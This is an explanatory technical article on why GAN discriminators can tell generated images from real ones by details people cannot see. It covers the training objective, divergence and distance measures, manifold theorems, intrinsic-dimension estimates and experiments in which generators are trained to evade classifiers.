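# How GAN discriminators separate generated samples from data by imperceptible details

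## How a generator and a discriminator are trained against each other

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks, a generator and a discriminator, trained against each other so that the generator learns to produce new samples resembling a collection of real data. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator takes a sample and estimates the probability that it came from the real data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police.

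A discriminator can often distinguish generated pictures from real ones almost without error, even when a person sees nothing wrong with the generated ones. This is partly because of the mathematics of the training objective and partly because of the geometry of images.

### The two networks and their updates

The generator turns a latent code z, a vector of random numbers drawn from a simple fixed distribution such as a bell curve, into a sample G(z). Because the codes are random, the generator defines a probability distribution over images, though not through an explicit formula. Drawing a sample from this distribution is easy, but computing how probable it makes a given photograph is generally not feasible. That rules out the classical way of fitting a model, which is to adjust it until the real examples become as probable as possible. The discriminator provides a different signal to train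 on.

Training alternates between the networks. One round of the 2014 algorithm goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of codes and an equally large batch of real examples. Change the discriminator's weights by a small step that raises its output on the real examples and lowers it on the generated ones.
2. Draw a fresh batch of codes. Holding the discriminator fixed, change the generator's weights by a small step that raises the discriminator's output on the generated samples.

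Each round of training can include several discriminator updates. Goodfellow and colleagues used one, which requires the least computation. They reasoned that training the discriminator to completion in every round would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, lead to overfitting.

The generator never receives a real example. In step 2, the chain rule carries the gradient from the discriminator's output back through the pixels of the generated image to the generator's weights. The generator therefore learns about the data only through how the discriminator's output would change if each pixel were slightly brighter.

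### The objective and the best possible discriminator

Both steps refer to a single quantity. Let D(x) be the discriminator's output on a sample x. Then

V(D, G) = E log D(x) + E log(1 − D(G(z)))

where E stands for an average, over real examples x in the left-hand term and over codes z in the right-hand one. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so V is at most 0, and it reaches 0 only for a perfect discriminator, one that outputs 1 on all real data and 0 on all generated samples. The discriminator's updates push V up and the generator's push it down.

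The generator affects only the term of V that contains G, so it lowers V by minimising log(1 − D), where D is now the discriminator's output on a generated sample. The discriminator normally computes a raw score and squashes it into the range from 0 to 1 to get D. With respect to that score, log(1 − D) has a slope of size D. It is called the saturating loss because it is nearly flat early in training, when the samples are poor and D is close to 0 on all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested minimising −log D, the non-saturating loss, which has the same fixed point but a slope of size 1 − D, and so gives much stronger gradients at the start. At D = 0.01, the saturating loss has a slope of size 0.01 and the non-saturating loss a slope of size 0.99.

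With the saturating loss, one network's gain is exactly the other's loss. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this zero-sum game as interesting mostly because it is easy to analyse. The results that follow apply to this game, and only loosely to training the generator with −log D.

Suppose the generator stays fixed, and ask which discriminator makes V largest. Let p(x) be the probability (strictly, the density) of x under the data and q(x) its probability under the generator. If the discriminator may take any value at any point, each point can be settled separately. The contribution of x to V is

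p log D + q log(1 − D).

Its derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D). Setting that to zero gives p(1 − D) = qD, and so

D* = p / (p + q).

The expression being maximised is concave in D, so this is a maximum. The formula also gives the probability that x is real when half of all samples are real and half are generated.

A case with two outcomes shows the sizes involved. Say the data consist of cats and dogs in equal shares, while the generator produces cats with probability 0.8 and dogs with probability 0.2, each cat and each dog being identical to every other. The best discriminator outputs 0.5/1.3 ≈ 0.385 on a cat and 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.714 on a dog. It cannot be sure of anything, since both outcomes occur in both sources. On an even mixture of real and generated samples, a judge who calls every cat generated and every dog real is right 65% of the time. With natural logarithms, the objective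 comes to

V = 0.5 log 0.385 + 0.5 log 0.714 + 0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 ≈ −1.285.

If the generator matched the data exactly, D* would be ½ everywhere and V would be −2 log 2 ≈ −1.386. The gap of about 0.101 is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data and generator distributions, a measure of their mismatch.

To see which, let m = (p + q)/2 be the even mixture of the two distributions. Since p + q = 2m, the discriminator's best output on real data satisfies log D* = log(p/m) − log 2, and likewise log(1 − D*) = log(q/m) − log 2. Averaging the first expression over the data and the second over the generator's samples gives

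V(D*, G) = KL(p, m) + KL(q, m) − 2 log 2.

KL(p, m) here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/m) over samples from p. Half the sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD for short, a measure of difference that is 0 when the distributions are equal and never exceeds log 2. So

V(D*, G) = 2 JSD(p, q) − 2 log 2.

In the example, the JSD is about 0.051, or about 7% of its maximum of 0.693. When the discriminator is ideal, lowering V therefore also lowers the JSD, which is lowest when the generator's distribution exactly matches the data distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and each update changes the generator's distribution directly. Real training meets neither condition. It changes the weights of a network in small steps, against a discriminator that is only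 roughly up to date, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge in their 2014 paper that the guarantee doesn't apply in that case.

The JSD depends only on the probabilities of outcomes, not on how much one sample resembles another. Suppose the generator produced only a third outcome, a cat with one pixel slightly off, which never occurs in the data. The best discriminator would then be perfect, V would be 0, and the JSD would be at its maximum. The same would be true if the generator produced only static.

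### Supports, distances and critics

The support of a distribution is the region where its samples fall. For natural images, the support is a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel grids, nearly all of which look like noise. Researchers usually picture it as a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space that contains it, like a curve in a plane.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives a simple example. The data are spread evenly along a vertical line segment in the plane, and the generator's samples are spread evenly along an identical segment a distance θ to the side. When θ is not zero, the segments don't overlap and the JSD is log 2, however small θ is. At θ = 0 the JSD jumps to zero. Because the JSD is the same at every other distance, the generator can't use it to work out which way to move.

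The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. For the two segments, it is θ. Weng (2019), in *From GAN to WGAN*, calculates it for ten shovelfuls of dirt in a row of four piles. Turning piles of 3, 2, 1 and 4 into piles of 1, 2, 4 and 3 takes two shovelfuls from the first pile to the second, two from the second to the third, and one from the fourth to the third. These five moves each cover the distance between neighboring piles, so the average over all ten shovelfuls is half that distance.

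Searching over all ways of moving the mass is infeasible for images, but a classical duality theorem gives another way to express the Wasserstein distance. It equals the largest possible gap between a function's average on real data and its average on generated samples, provided the function has a Lipschitz limit of 1. A Lipschitz limit caps how fast a function's output can change as its input moves. With a limit of K, the outputs for two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most Kd. Without this cap, multiplying every output by a thousand would multiply the gap by a thousand, so the size of the gap would be meaningless.

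A network in this role is called a critic. A discriminator estimates a probability between 0 and 1, whereas a critic returns an unbounded score and is trained to make the average scores of real and generated samples differ as much as the cap allows. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains that the name changed because a critic does not learn to classify. Once the two sources are fully separated, a discriminator's output flattens out at 0 and 1, while a critic's score can keep sloping from the generated samples towards the real ones. Arjovsky and colleagues imposed the cap by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, which they called a terrible way to do it.

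None of these quantities is what papers usually report about finished generators. The standard score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, FID, from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. The procedure passes the real images and 50,000 generated ones through Inception-v3, a network that had earlier learned to classify photographs, and records the activations of a late layer. It then summarises each set by its mean m and covariance matrix C, as though the activations followed a bell curve, and computes

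FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better.

FID combines quality and variety into one number, so it can hide large differences in either. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) compares two configurations of StyleGAN, a generator of faces. One produced high-quality faces with limited variety and the other produced faces that were practically all broken, yet their FID scores were almost equal. The paper proposes separate measures of precision and recall, which, like FID, use a classifier's features. To measure recall, it draws a sphere around each generated image, reaching to that image's third-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere. Precision is the share of generated images that fall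 inside spheres drawn the same way around real images. Low recall is a sign of mode dropping, a generator's failure to produce some kinds of sample that the data contain. BigGAN, a generator covering a thousand kinds of object, had very low recall for lemons and broccoli despite a good FID.

FID, precision and recall are all computed from features that a network learned for telling objects apart. A discriminator working on pixels isn't limited to those features, so a generator can score well on all three metrics and still produce images with many differences from real ones that the discriminator can use.

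### Where adversarial training is used in 2026

By 2026, the adversarial loss seems to be used more often as one part of a larger system than as the whole training method. It is common in image tokenizers, which compress an image into a compact code and decode it again. The decoder acts as the generator, but its input is the code of a real image rather than the random numbers a GAN would use. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) trains its tokenizer for 670,000 steps with a discriminator active from the first step, alongside losses that compare the output with the original. In the stage that works on pixels, *Semantically Steerable Image Tokenization* (2026) leaves the adversarial loss off for the first 20 epochs and updates the discriminator only every ninth iteration. Both use a PatchGAN, a small discriminator that judges an image patch by patch.

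Adversarial training can also speed up diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over many steps. Distillation trains a student model to generate images in one or a few steps, and a discriminator pushes the student's output towards realism. *NitroFusion2* (2026) still uses the log D and log(1 − D) terms of the 2014 GAN loss, but its discriminator is a frozen diffusion model with small trainable parts attached. *ROAD* (2026) distils large text-to-image models with an adversarial loss alone. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) uses images from the slower eight-step teacher, instead of real images, as the discriminator's "real" examples.

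Adversarial post-training, which is closely related to GAN training, further trains an already trained generative model with a discriminator's loss. It has produced one-step video generators. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the last of three training stages for a music and sound model, which can then generate up to six minutes and twenty seconds of audio in under two seconds on a data-centre chip. The model's autoencoder is trained with a separate adversarial loss.

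Some groups still train GANs from scratch. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) argues that GANs built on transformers can be competitive one-step image generators. Other strong one-step generators use no discriminator. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one called W-Flow, which computes how a batch of generated samples should move towards a batch of real ones and trains the generator to make that move. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, a standard test, W-Flow reaches an FID of 1.29 in a single step. The same comparison lists 2.30 for StyleGAN-XL, the best GAN included, and 2.38 for AdvFlow, a newer adversarial model.

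A discriminator can still tell generated images from real ones when the generator has a good FID. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) took a GAN whose samples they considered remarkably good, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error fell rapidly towards zero, and in some runs it classified every image correctly after fewer than 50 updates. By the formula above, this result means that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the generated and real images is close to its maximum, although they look similar to the eye.

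## Why thin supports allow a perfect discriminator

Arjovsky and Bottou used geometry to explain why their fresh discriminator succeeded so quickly. A surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it is thin, meaning it has no volume, like a sheet of paper with zero thickness. If generated and real images lie on two different thin surfaces, those surfaces will hardly ever overlap by more than a negligible amount, so some function can tell the two kinds of image apart without error. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a generator's output is thin, relied on earlier work for the claim that image data are thin too, and argued that an exact match between the surfaces is too fragile to occur.

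### The generator's output has no more dimensions than its latent code

A colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel. A generator might make it from a latent code of 100 numbers. Adjusting the code can change the picture in at most 100 independent directions, so the samples should lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions in a 12,288-dimensional space.

This needs a proof, because a function with few inputs can fill a space of many dimensions. A Peano curve, for example, takes a single number and passes through every point of a square. Lemma 1 of the 2017 paper rules this out for networks that alternate affine layers, which multiply their input by a matrix and add a constant, with the usual nonlinearities. One of these, the rectifier, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a network of rectifiers, all the codes that give positive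 inputs to the same set of rectifiers go through the same affine map, and an affine map of 100 numbers produces a flat piece of at most 100 dimensions. A finite network has finitely many such sets, so its samples all lie on finitely many flat pieces. Smooth increasing nonlinearities, such as the sigmoid, bend the pieces without adding dimensions.

### Two thin surfaces almost never coincide

Two curves in a plane usually cross at isolated points. They could also run together for a stretch, but the slightest nudge to one curve would end that overlap, whereas a crossing would only move a little. In general, surfaces of m and p dimensions in a space of n dimensions cross in a set of m + p − n dimensions. For example, two sheets in a room cross along a curve (2 + 2 − 3 = 1). When the result is negative, as it is for two wires in a room (1 + 1 − 3 = −1), they typically miss each other. For the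 generator above, the data surface would need at least 12,188 dimensions before we should expect any crossing.

By Lemma 2, if each surface is shifted by its own random amount, then with probability 1 the two do not "perfectly align". The proof is short when m + p is less than n. The shifted surfaces meet only if the difference between the two shifts equals the difference between a point on one surface and a point on the other. These differences between points form a set of at most m + p dimensions, which has no volume in n-dimensional space, so the difference between two continuous random shifts lies outside it with probability 1. By Lemma 3, when surfaces cross without perfectly aligning, their intersection makes up a zero share of each.

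The definition of perfect alignment is too broad for this argument because it includes curves that touch at a single tangent point, and one shared point doesn't prevent perfect discrimination. Lui, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Manifold Learning on Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaced it with "positive alignment", where the surfaces coincide over a nonzero share of their extent. They proved that the Jensen-Shannon divergence can fall below log 2 only in that case.

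Training, however, moves the generator's surface towards the data, so its position isn't random. In the 2014 theory, the ideal end point is an exact match. Lemma 2 allows such a match but shows that it has no tolerance for error, and training in finite steps always leaves some error. Applying the lemma to trained networks is plausible but not proved, because the lemma's nudge moves a surface as a whole, while an error in the generator's weights deforms it in particular ways.

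### Constructing the discriminator

Suppose first that the two supports are closed and bounded and do not touch. The smallest distance between them, δ, is then greater than zero. If we thicken each support by δ/3 on every side, the thickened versions still don't touch. By a standard result in topology, there is a smooth function that equals 1 on the thickened data support and 0 on the thickened generator support. This function is a perfect discriminator (Theorem 2.1), and because it is constant around every sample, its gradient there is zero.

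For surfaces that cross, Theorem 2.2 assumes that neither distribution places positive probability on a negligible part of its surface, so samples fall on the crossing with probability zero. Each real point off the crossing has a ball around it that contains no part of the generator's surface, and each generated point off the crossing has a ball that contains no part of the data's surface. Shrinking the largest such ball around each point to a third of its radius ensures that no ball around a real point overlaps one around a generated point. The discriminator outputs 1 inside the balls around real points and 0 everywhere else. The balls' radii approach zero near the crossing, so the discriminator must get steeper without limit.

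Theorem 2.3 shows that for any two thin surfaces that don't align, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite in both directions, however close together the surfaces lie. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, attributes the problem to combining the Jensen-Shannon divergence with thin supports, not to the divergence itself, which remains a valid way to compare distributions.

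Lowering the Wasserstein distance doesn't remove the perfect discriminator either. Lui and colleagues proved that within any Wasserstein distance of the data, however small, there are distributions whose supports overlap negligibly with the data's. These distributions are also dense in that neighbourhood, so every distribution there has one arbitrarily close to it.

### Two segments a thousandth apart

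Suppose the real data are spread evenly along the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and the generated samples along the segment from (0, d) to (1, d), with d = 0.001. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions is log 2 for any d above zero, while the Wasserstein distance is d, as in the parallel lines example from Arjovsky and colleagues.

A function that jumps from 1 to 0 halfway between the segments is a perfect discriminator. A network's output has to change continuously, so consider instead

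D(x, y) = σ(k(d/2 − y)),

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the sigmoid, is the usual squashing function and k is the slope of the raw score. For D to be 0.99 on the real segment, kd/2 must equal ln 99 ≈ 4.595, so k ≈ 9,190. By symmetry, D is then 0.01 on the generated segment.

The last column of the table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence computed from the discriminator's loss when k can't exceed 1. The calculation uses V = 2 JSD − 2 log 2, as though the discriminator were ideal.

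| Gap d | True JSD | Wasserstein distance | k needed for 0.99 and 0.01 | JSD computed with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 1 | 9.19 | 0.219 |
| 0.001 | 0.693 | 0.001 | 9,190 | 0.00025 |
| 0.000001 | 0.693 | 0.000001 | 9,190,000 | 0.00000025 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | impossible | 0 |

The gentle discriminator gives nearly the same output on both segments, while the steep one gives clearly different outputs. The divergence computed with the gentle discriminator also shrinks as the segments approach each other, although the true divergence does not.

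A discriminator's score can be less steep for pictures than this example suggests, because small differences add up over many values. If a generated picture differs from a real one by 0.001 in each of its 12,288 values, the straight-line distance between them is 0.001 × √12,288 ≈ 0.111. The score then needs a slope of only about 83 along the line between them.

### A fresh discriminator against a frozen generator

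Arjovsky and Bottou's experiment used DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN. They tested it after 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the training data), and a new discriminator succeeded quickly at all three stages. The fastest runs reached full accuracy in under 50 updates as measured by a running average, which lags behind the current accuracy, so they actually reached it even sooner.

Arjovsky and Bottou thought the supports probably did intersect after 25 epochs. A discriminator could still separate the distributions easily, which they took as a sign that the distributions were thin and not just far apart. The experiment is stronger evidence that the Jensen-Shannon divergence is near its maximum than that the distributions are thin. Any discriminator's loss gives a lower bound on the divergence, so one that separates the distributions almost perfectly shows that the divergence is near its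 maximum. But distributions can be almost perfectly separable without being thin.

Suppose the real data are copies of a single 64 × 64 color picture, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to every value. The generated samples are copies with the same kind of noise, but every value is 0.005 brighter. Both distributions cover the whole space, so no perfect discriminator exists. But the average brightness of a copy, taken over its 12,288 values, has a standard deviation of only 0.05/√12,288 ≈ 0.00045, and the shift is about eleven times that. A discriminator that sets a threshold on average brightness, halfway between the means of the two distributions, makes fewer than one mistake in ten million.

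Visible flaws could also have helped the discriminator, since people can often spot what is wrong with DCGAN's pictures. A discriminator can also separate real from generated images by memorising training examples, but probably not within 50 updates. At 64 images per update, it would have processed only 3,200 real images, with few repeats if the dataset was large.

### How thin image data are

*Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) collects the reasons for believing that images lie on a thin surface. One is that natural images are rare among all possible pixel grids, yet slightly deforming a natural image usually gives another one. Another is the success of generative models. The number of examples needed to learn a general distribution grows exponentially with its dimension, so this success suggests that images have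 few dimensions that matter.

Neither argument proves that the volume is exactly zero, because a random point would almost never land in a tiny full-dimensional region either.

Researchers have tried to measure the dimension directly. On a curve, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a sheet it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵐ. The distances from a sample to its nearest neighbours therefore give an estimate of m. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used

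m = 1 / average of log(Tₖ/Tⱼ),

where Tⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour and the average runs over all samples and all j below k. For ImageNet, whose images contain 150,528 values each, they obtained between 26 and 43 dimensions, depending on k. For CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the range was 9 to 26, and for the handwritten digits of MNIST it was 7 to 13. As a check, they had BigGAN generate dogs with all but ten of its 128 code entries fixed at zero, and the estimates settled around ten.

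Another method estimates the dimension of the surface with a trained diffusion model. The model learns which direction a slightly noisy sample must move in to become more probable, and close to a thin surface that direction is perpendicular to the surface. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) collects many of these directions around one sample and counts how many are independent. The remaining directions run along the surface, so their number is its dimension. On spheres with 10 and 50 dimensions, the method gave 11 and 51. On a curve winding through 100 dimensions, it correctly gave 1, while a method designed for flat shapes gave 98.

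Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of real images vary widely between methods. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to MNIST's digit 1 and got results from about 8 to 85. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes an earlier set of nearest-neighbour estimates as severe underestimates. Estimates also vary with resolution. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports about 97 dimensions for MNIST at its usual 28 × 28 pixels and about 30 after shrinking the images to 12 × 12.

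The geometric argument still holds despite errors of this size. A 152-dimensional surface and a generator with a 100-number code add up to 252 dimensions, well below the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Even if the highest ImageNet estimate were a thousand times too low, the sum would still be far below the image's 150,528 dimensions.

Camera noise is a more serious problem because it disturbs each pixel separately and so spreads photographs in every direction. In *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) photographed the same scale models under a bright reference light and at five simulated night-time light levels, keeping the images aligned to within a pixel. The estimated dimension was between 2 and 3 for the bright images and between 31 and 36 for the darkest, where the noise had roughly nineteen times the power of the signal. Since the scenes were identical, they attributed the increase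 to noise.

If that noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the true dimension of the dark images is the full number of pixels, and 36 is far too low. Rueff and colleagues warn that their two estimators tend to underestimate high dimensions, and they rely only on the differences between light levels. So a low estimate is good evidence that images vary a lot in only a few directions, but it can't rule out that they also vary a little in all the others. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues mention a looser version of the hypothesis, in which most of the probability lies near a thin surface and not exactly on it. This seems the safer description of photographs.

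### One thin support is enough

A perfect discriminator can exist even when the photographs are noisy. Arjovsky and Bottou point out that the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a thin distribution and a noisy copy of it is at its maximum, however weak the noise, because the noisy samples have zero probability of landing exactly on the thin surface. By the same reasoning, a discriminator that outputs 0 on the generator's surface and 1 everywhere else is perfect even if the real data fill every dimension. Lemma 1 alone then guarantees that a perfect discriminator exists, as long as the latent code has fewer dimensions than the image and pixel values are continuous.

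Such a discriminator is much harder to approximate than the one for parallel segments. In one example, the generated samples lie on the segment (t, 0) and the real data is spread evenly over a strip reaching 0.001 to either side of it. A discriminator with the same slope as before, 9,190, and an output of 0.01 on the segment reaches one half at a distance of 0.0005, so it misclassifies half of the real data. A steeper slope reduces the error, but no finite slope removes it. The thinness of the data therefore matters more for whether a moderately steep function can approximate a perfect discriminator than for whether one exists.

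If the latent code has as many dimensions as the image, Lemma 1 sets no useful limit, and the generator's samples may fill a region with volume. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) notes that many other models, including normalizing flows and variational autoencoders, spread probability over the full space, which contradicts the thinness of the data. If the data are exactly thin, a perfect discriminator still exists, and it outputs 1 on the data surface and 0 elsewhere. If both distributions fill a region and the regions overlap, no perfect discriminator exists, and the best one outputs p/(p + q). It may still be right nearly always, as with the brightened picture. Adversarial flow models have a full-size code, but their training still runs into vanishing gradients.

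### Data in separate pieces

A dataset with several kinds of object may consist of separate surfaces with different dimensions, as Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argued in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*. One can probably deform any handwritten 2 into any other without leaving the 2s, but deforming a 2 into an 8 produces shapes in between that are neither. Brown and colleagues estimated the dimension of each class separately and found that it varied widely between classes in five of six datasets.

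To test for separation, Brown and colleagues compared one generative model trained on a whole dataset with a group of models that each learned one class, using the same total amount of computation. The models were Wasserstein autoencoders, which also turn random codes into images. Splitting by class improved the FID from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 51.2 to 36.8 on a similar set of clothing pictures. Splitting at random made both scores worse, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. On CIFAR-100, splitting by class worsened the FID from 145 to 210, which they attributed to having too few images per class.

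When the data lies in separate pieces, training cannot entirely remove the mismatch between the data and the generator's output. A generator is a continuous function, and its codes come from a distribution in one piece, so the support of its output is also in one piece. If it covers both the 2s and the 8s, some codes must produce something in between. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) gives a lower limit on how many. If two equally common kinds of data lie a distance A apart and the generator has a Lipschitz limit of L, the codes for the two kinds must be at least A/L apart. When codes follow a bell curve and A/L = 1, the paper's formula limits the share of samples that can land on the data to about 64%. A generator with a larger L can move from one kind to the other within a narrower band of codes, so fewer samples fall in between.

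A discriminator could detect these stray samples even if the generator matched the data exactly everywhere else. If they were the only flaw, it would catch only some of the generated samples.

### Pixels with 256 values

Theorem 2.2 assumes that no single image has positive probability. The assumption fails for stored images, because each value in an ordinary image file is one of 256 levels. There are therefore finitely many possible files, so some must have positive probability, and two distributions over them can overlap.

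Rounding can erase the difference between the two segments. If each coordinate is rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/255, a height of 0.001 becomes 0, so the segments coincide and the Jensen-Shannon divergence drops from log 2 to zero. At a gap of 0.003, the upper segment rounds to 1/255 and the divergence stays at its maximum, log 2.

Two image files match only if all of their thousands of values round to the same levels, so a counting argument can replace the geometric one. A generator whose only source of randomness is a code of 100 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, can produce at most 2³²⁰⁰ different files, or about 10⁹⁶³. Suppose that camera noise leaves each of a photograph's 12,288 values equally likely to take either of two neighbouring levels. A single scene then has 2¹²²⁸⁸ possible files, or about 10³⁶⁹⁹, and the generator can reproduce only a tiny fraction of them. A discriminator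 that labelled every file the generator can produce as generated, and every other file as real, would therefore make no mistakes on generated files and almost none on photographs.

Rounding limits how steep a discriminator needs to be. On a scale from 0 to 1, two different files are always at least 1/255 apart. If the supports share no file, a function whose slope never exceeds about 2,340 can output 0.99 on every real image and 0.01 on every generated one.

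During training, the generator's output usually reaches the discriminator unrounded, since rounding would block the gradient. Real images loaded straight from files have pixel values that are all multiples of 1/255, which is almost never true of generated images. This difference alone allows a perfect discriminator, even if the generator's images would be flawless after rounding.

### A discriminator that exists and one that training can find

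The theorems concern all possible functions, but training searches only those that one network can represent, using a finite set of examples and small weight updates. Lui and colleagues point out that training therefore works with a lower bound on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the best value that a network of limited size can reach. They left open whether their results about shared supports also hold for this bound.

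A perfect discriminator can exist and still be extremely hard to find by training. Suppose that the lowest bits of every real image contained a checksum computed from the rest of the picture with a secret key. Anyone with the key could identify generated images almost without error, but if the checksum is cryptographically secure, no feasible amount of training on examples would find that rule. Nor could training feasibly find the discriminator that recognises all 10⁹⁶³ possible outputs of a generator, unless the outputs have something simpler in common. A rule that checks for multiples of 1/255 is easy to write down, but it requires a function that rises and falls 255 times across the range of a single pixel value, and gradient descent may well not find it.

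Thin supports alone therefore do not explain why the fresh discriminators in the DCGAN experiment needed so few updates. The generated images must also have differed from the real ones in ways that a convolutional network learns easily. The discriminator's task is harder in ordinary training because the generator changes after every one or few discriminator updates. The discriminator may remain far from perfect even when a new one, given enough time to train against the same generator, could separate the generated samples from the data completely.

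## Differences a network detects and a person does not see

Only experiments can show which differences a trained network finds and which of those a person can see. In this section, a difference between generated and real images is detectable if some classifier trained on examples of both beats chance on new samples, and imperceptible if people looking at the same samples do no better than chance.

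Some differences that a network can detect are also visible to people, such as the smeared faces of early GANs. And when people can't see a difference, a network can't always detect one either. For example, if we label real photographs "real" or "generated" by tossing a coin, neither people nor classifiers can beat chance on new ones.

Both properties also depend on who or what is judging. *BIAS-ID* (Ricker, Fischer and Quiring, 2026) cites several studies in which people could no longer reliably tell generated images from real ones. Classifiers vary at least as much. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of generated images that had fooled people and that almost all existing detectors also labelled real. A new classifier trained on such images might do better, so the failure of existing detectors doesn't prove that a difference is undetectable.

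### Differences in format

The simplest imperceptible differences come from the way a computer stores data. For example, the pixel values in a stored photograph are multiples of 1/255, while a generator's are continuous. Rounding changes a value by at most about 0.002, which nobody would notice, though a network may also struggle to learn the rule that separates the two kinds of image.

Text gives an easier case. Networks usually receive a word as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, where the entry for the actual word is 1 and the rest are 0. A text generator produces a probability for every word, perhaps 0.98 for "cat" and 0.02 shared among the others. A reader who sees only the most probable word at each position reads an ordinary sentence. A discriminator that receives the probabilities can add up the squares of the entries, which gives exactly 1 for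 a real word and at most 0.98² + 0.02² ≈ 0.961 for the generated one. This rule is smooth and simple, so a network should learn it quickly, and it works however good the generated text is.

Picking a definite word before passing the text to the discriminator would remove the difference, but it would also block the gradient to the generator, as rounding does for pixels.

### Useful patterns that people miss

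Imperceptible patterns can also be part of a photograph's content. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) started with small photographs of ten kinds of object. They chose a random label for each photograph and changed its pixels slightly until a trained classifier gave that label. A picture of a dog might then be labeled "cat" but still look like a dog to any person.

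They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures and their apparently wrong labels. It classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the slight pixel changes connected the training pictures to their labels, so those changes must have contained patterns that also go with those labels in unaltered photographs. The first classifier had been using these patterns, which people don't see.

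Later work has narrowed the claim. In a published response, Nakkiran (2019) constructed alterations that fool a classifier but are of no use in training a new one, so some alterations only exploit flaws in a particular classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the patterns lose most of their usefulness when networks are trained in other ways, such as without labels. It seems safest to conclude only that imperceptible patterns can help with a particular task and training method. A discriminator's task is to separate two sources of images, so any pattern more common in one source than the other can help it.

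### Separate classifiers against finished generators

Unlike a GAN's discriminator, which trains against a generator that keeps changing, a separate classifier can train on images from a finished one. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential Training of GANs Against GAN-classifiers*, used separate classifiers to test whether a generator runs out of detectable faults. They trained many copies of StyleGAN2, a face generator, from different random starting weights. They then trained classifiers on real photographs and images from 15 of these copies, and the classifiers caught 99.3% of the images generated by ten others. Classifiers trained on a single copy's images were unreliable on the others, so the traces left by separate training runs only partly overlap.

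Pathak and Dufour next trained new generators to fool both a frozen classifier and the generators' own discriminator. They added a term −φ log C to the generator's loss, where C is the classifier's estimated probability that an image is real. A weight φ of 0.001 was enough for the generators to learn to fool the classifier early in training. They then trained new classifiers on the new generators and repeated the process, each time requiring the generators to fool one classifier from every earlier round.

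| Round | Mean FID | Generated images caught by the previous round's classifiers | Generated images caught by new classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.98 | – | 99.3% |
| 1 | 36.62 | 2.8% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 36.67 | 1.3% | 95.7% |
| 3 | 36.39 | 1.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 36.83 | 1.8% | 85.8% |

The classifiers also correctly identified at least 95% of real photographs. In every round, the generators replaced the traces that earlier classifiers had relied on with new ones, with no visible loss of quality and almost no change in FID. The new traces were largely the same across independently trained generators. As Pathak and Dufour suggest, the falling figures in the last column may mean that the generators were starting to differ more from one another.

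Classifiers from rounds 1 to 4 detected less than 1% of the images from round 0. They had learned the traces left by their own round's generators and accepted the original StyleGAN2 images as real. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate against one generator without having learned anything general about what makes a photograph real.

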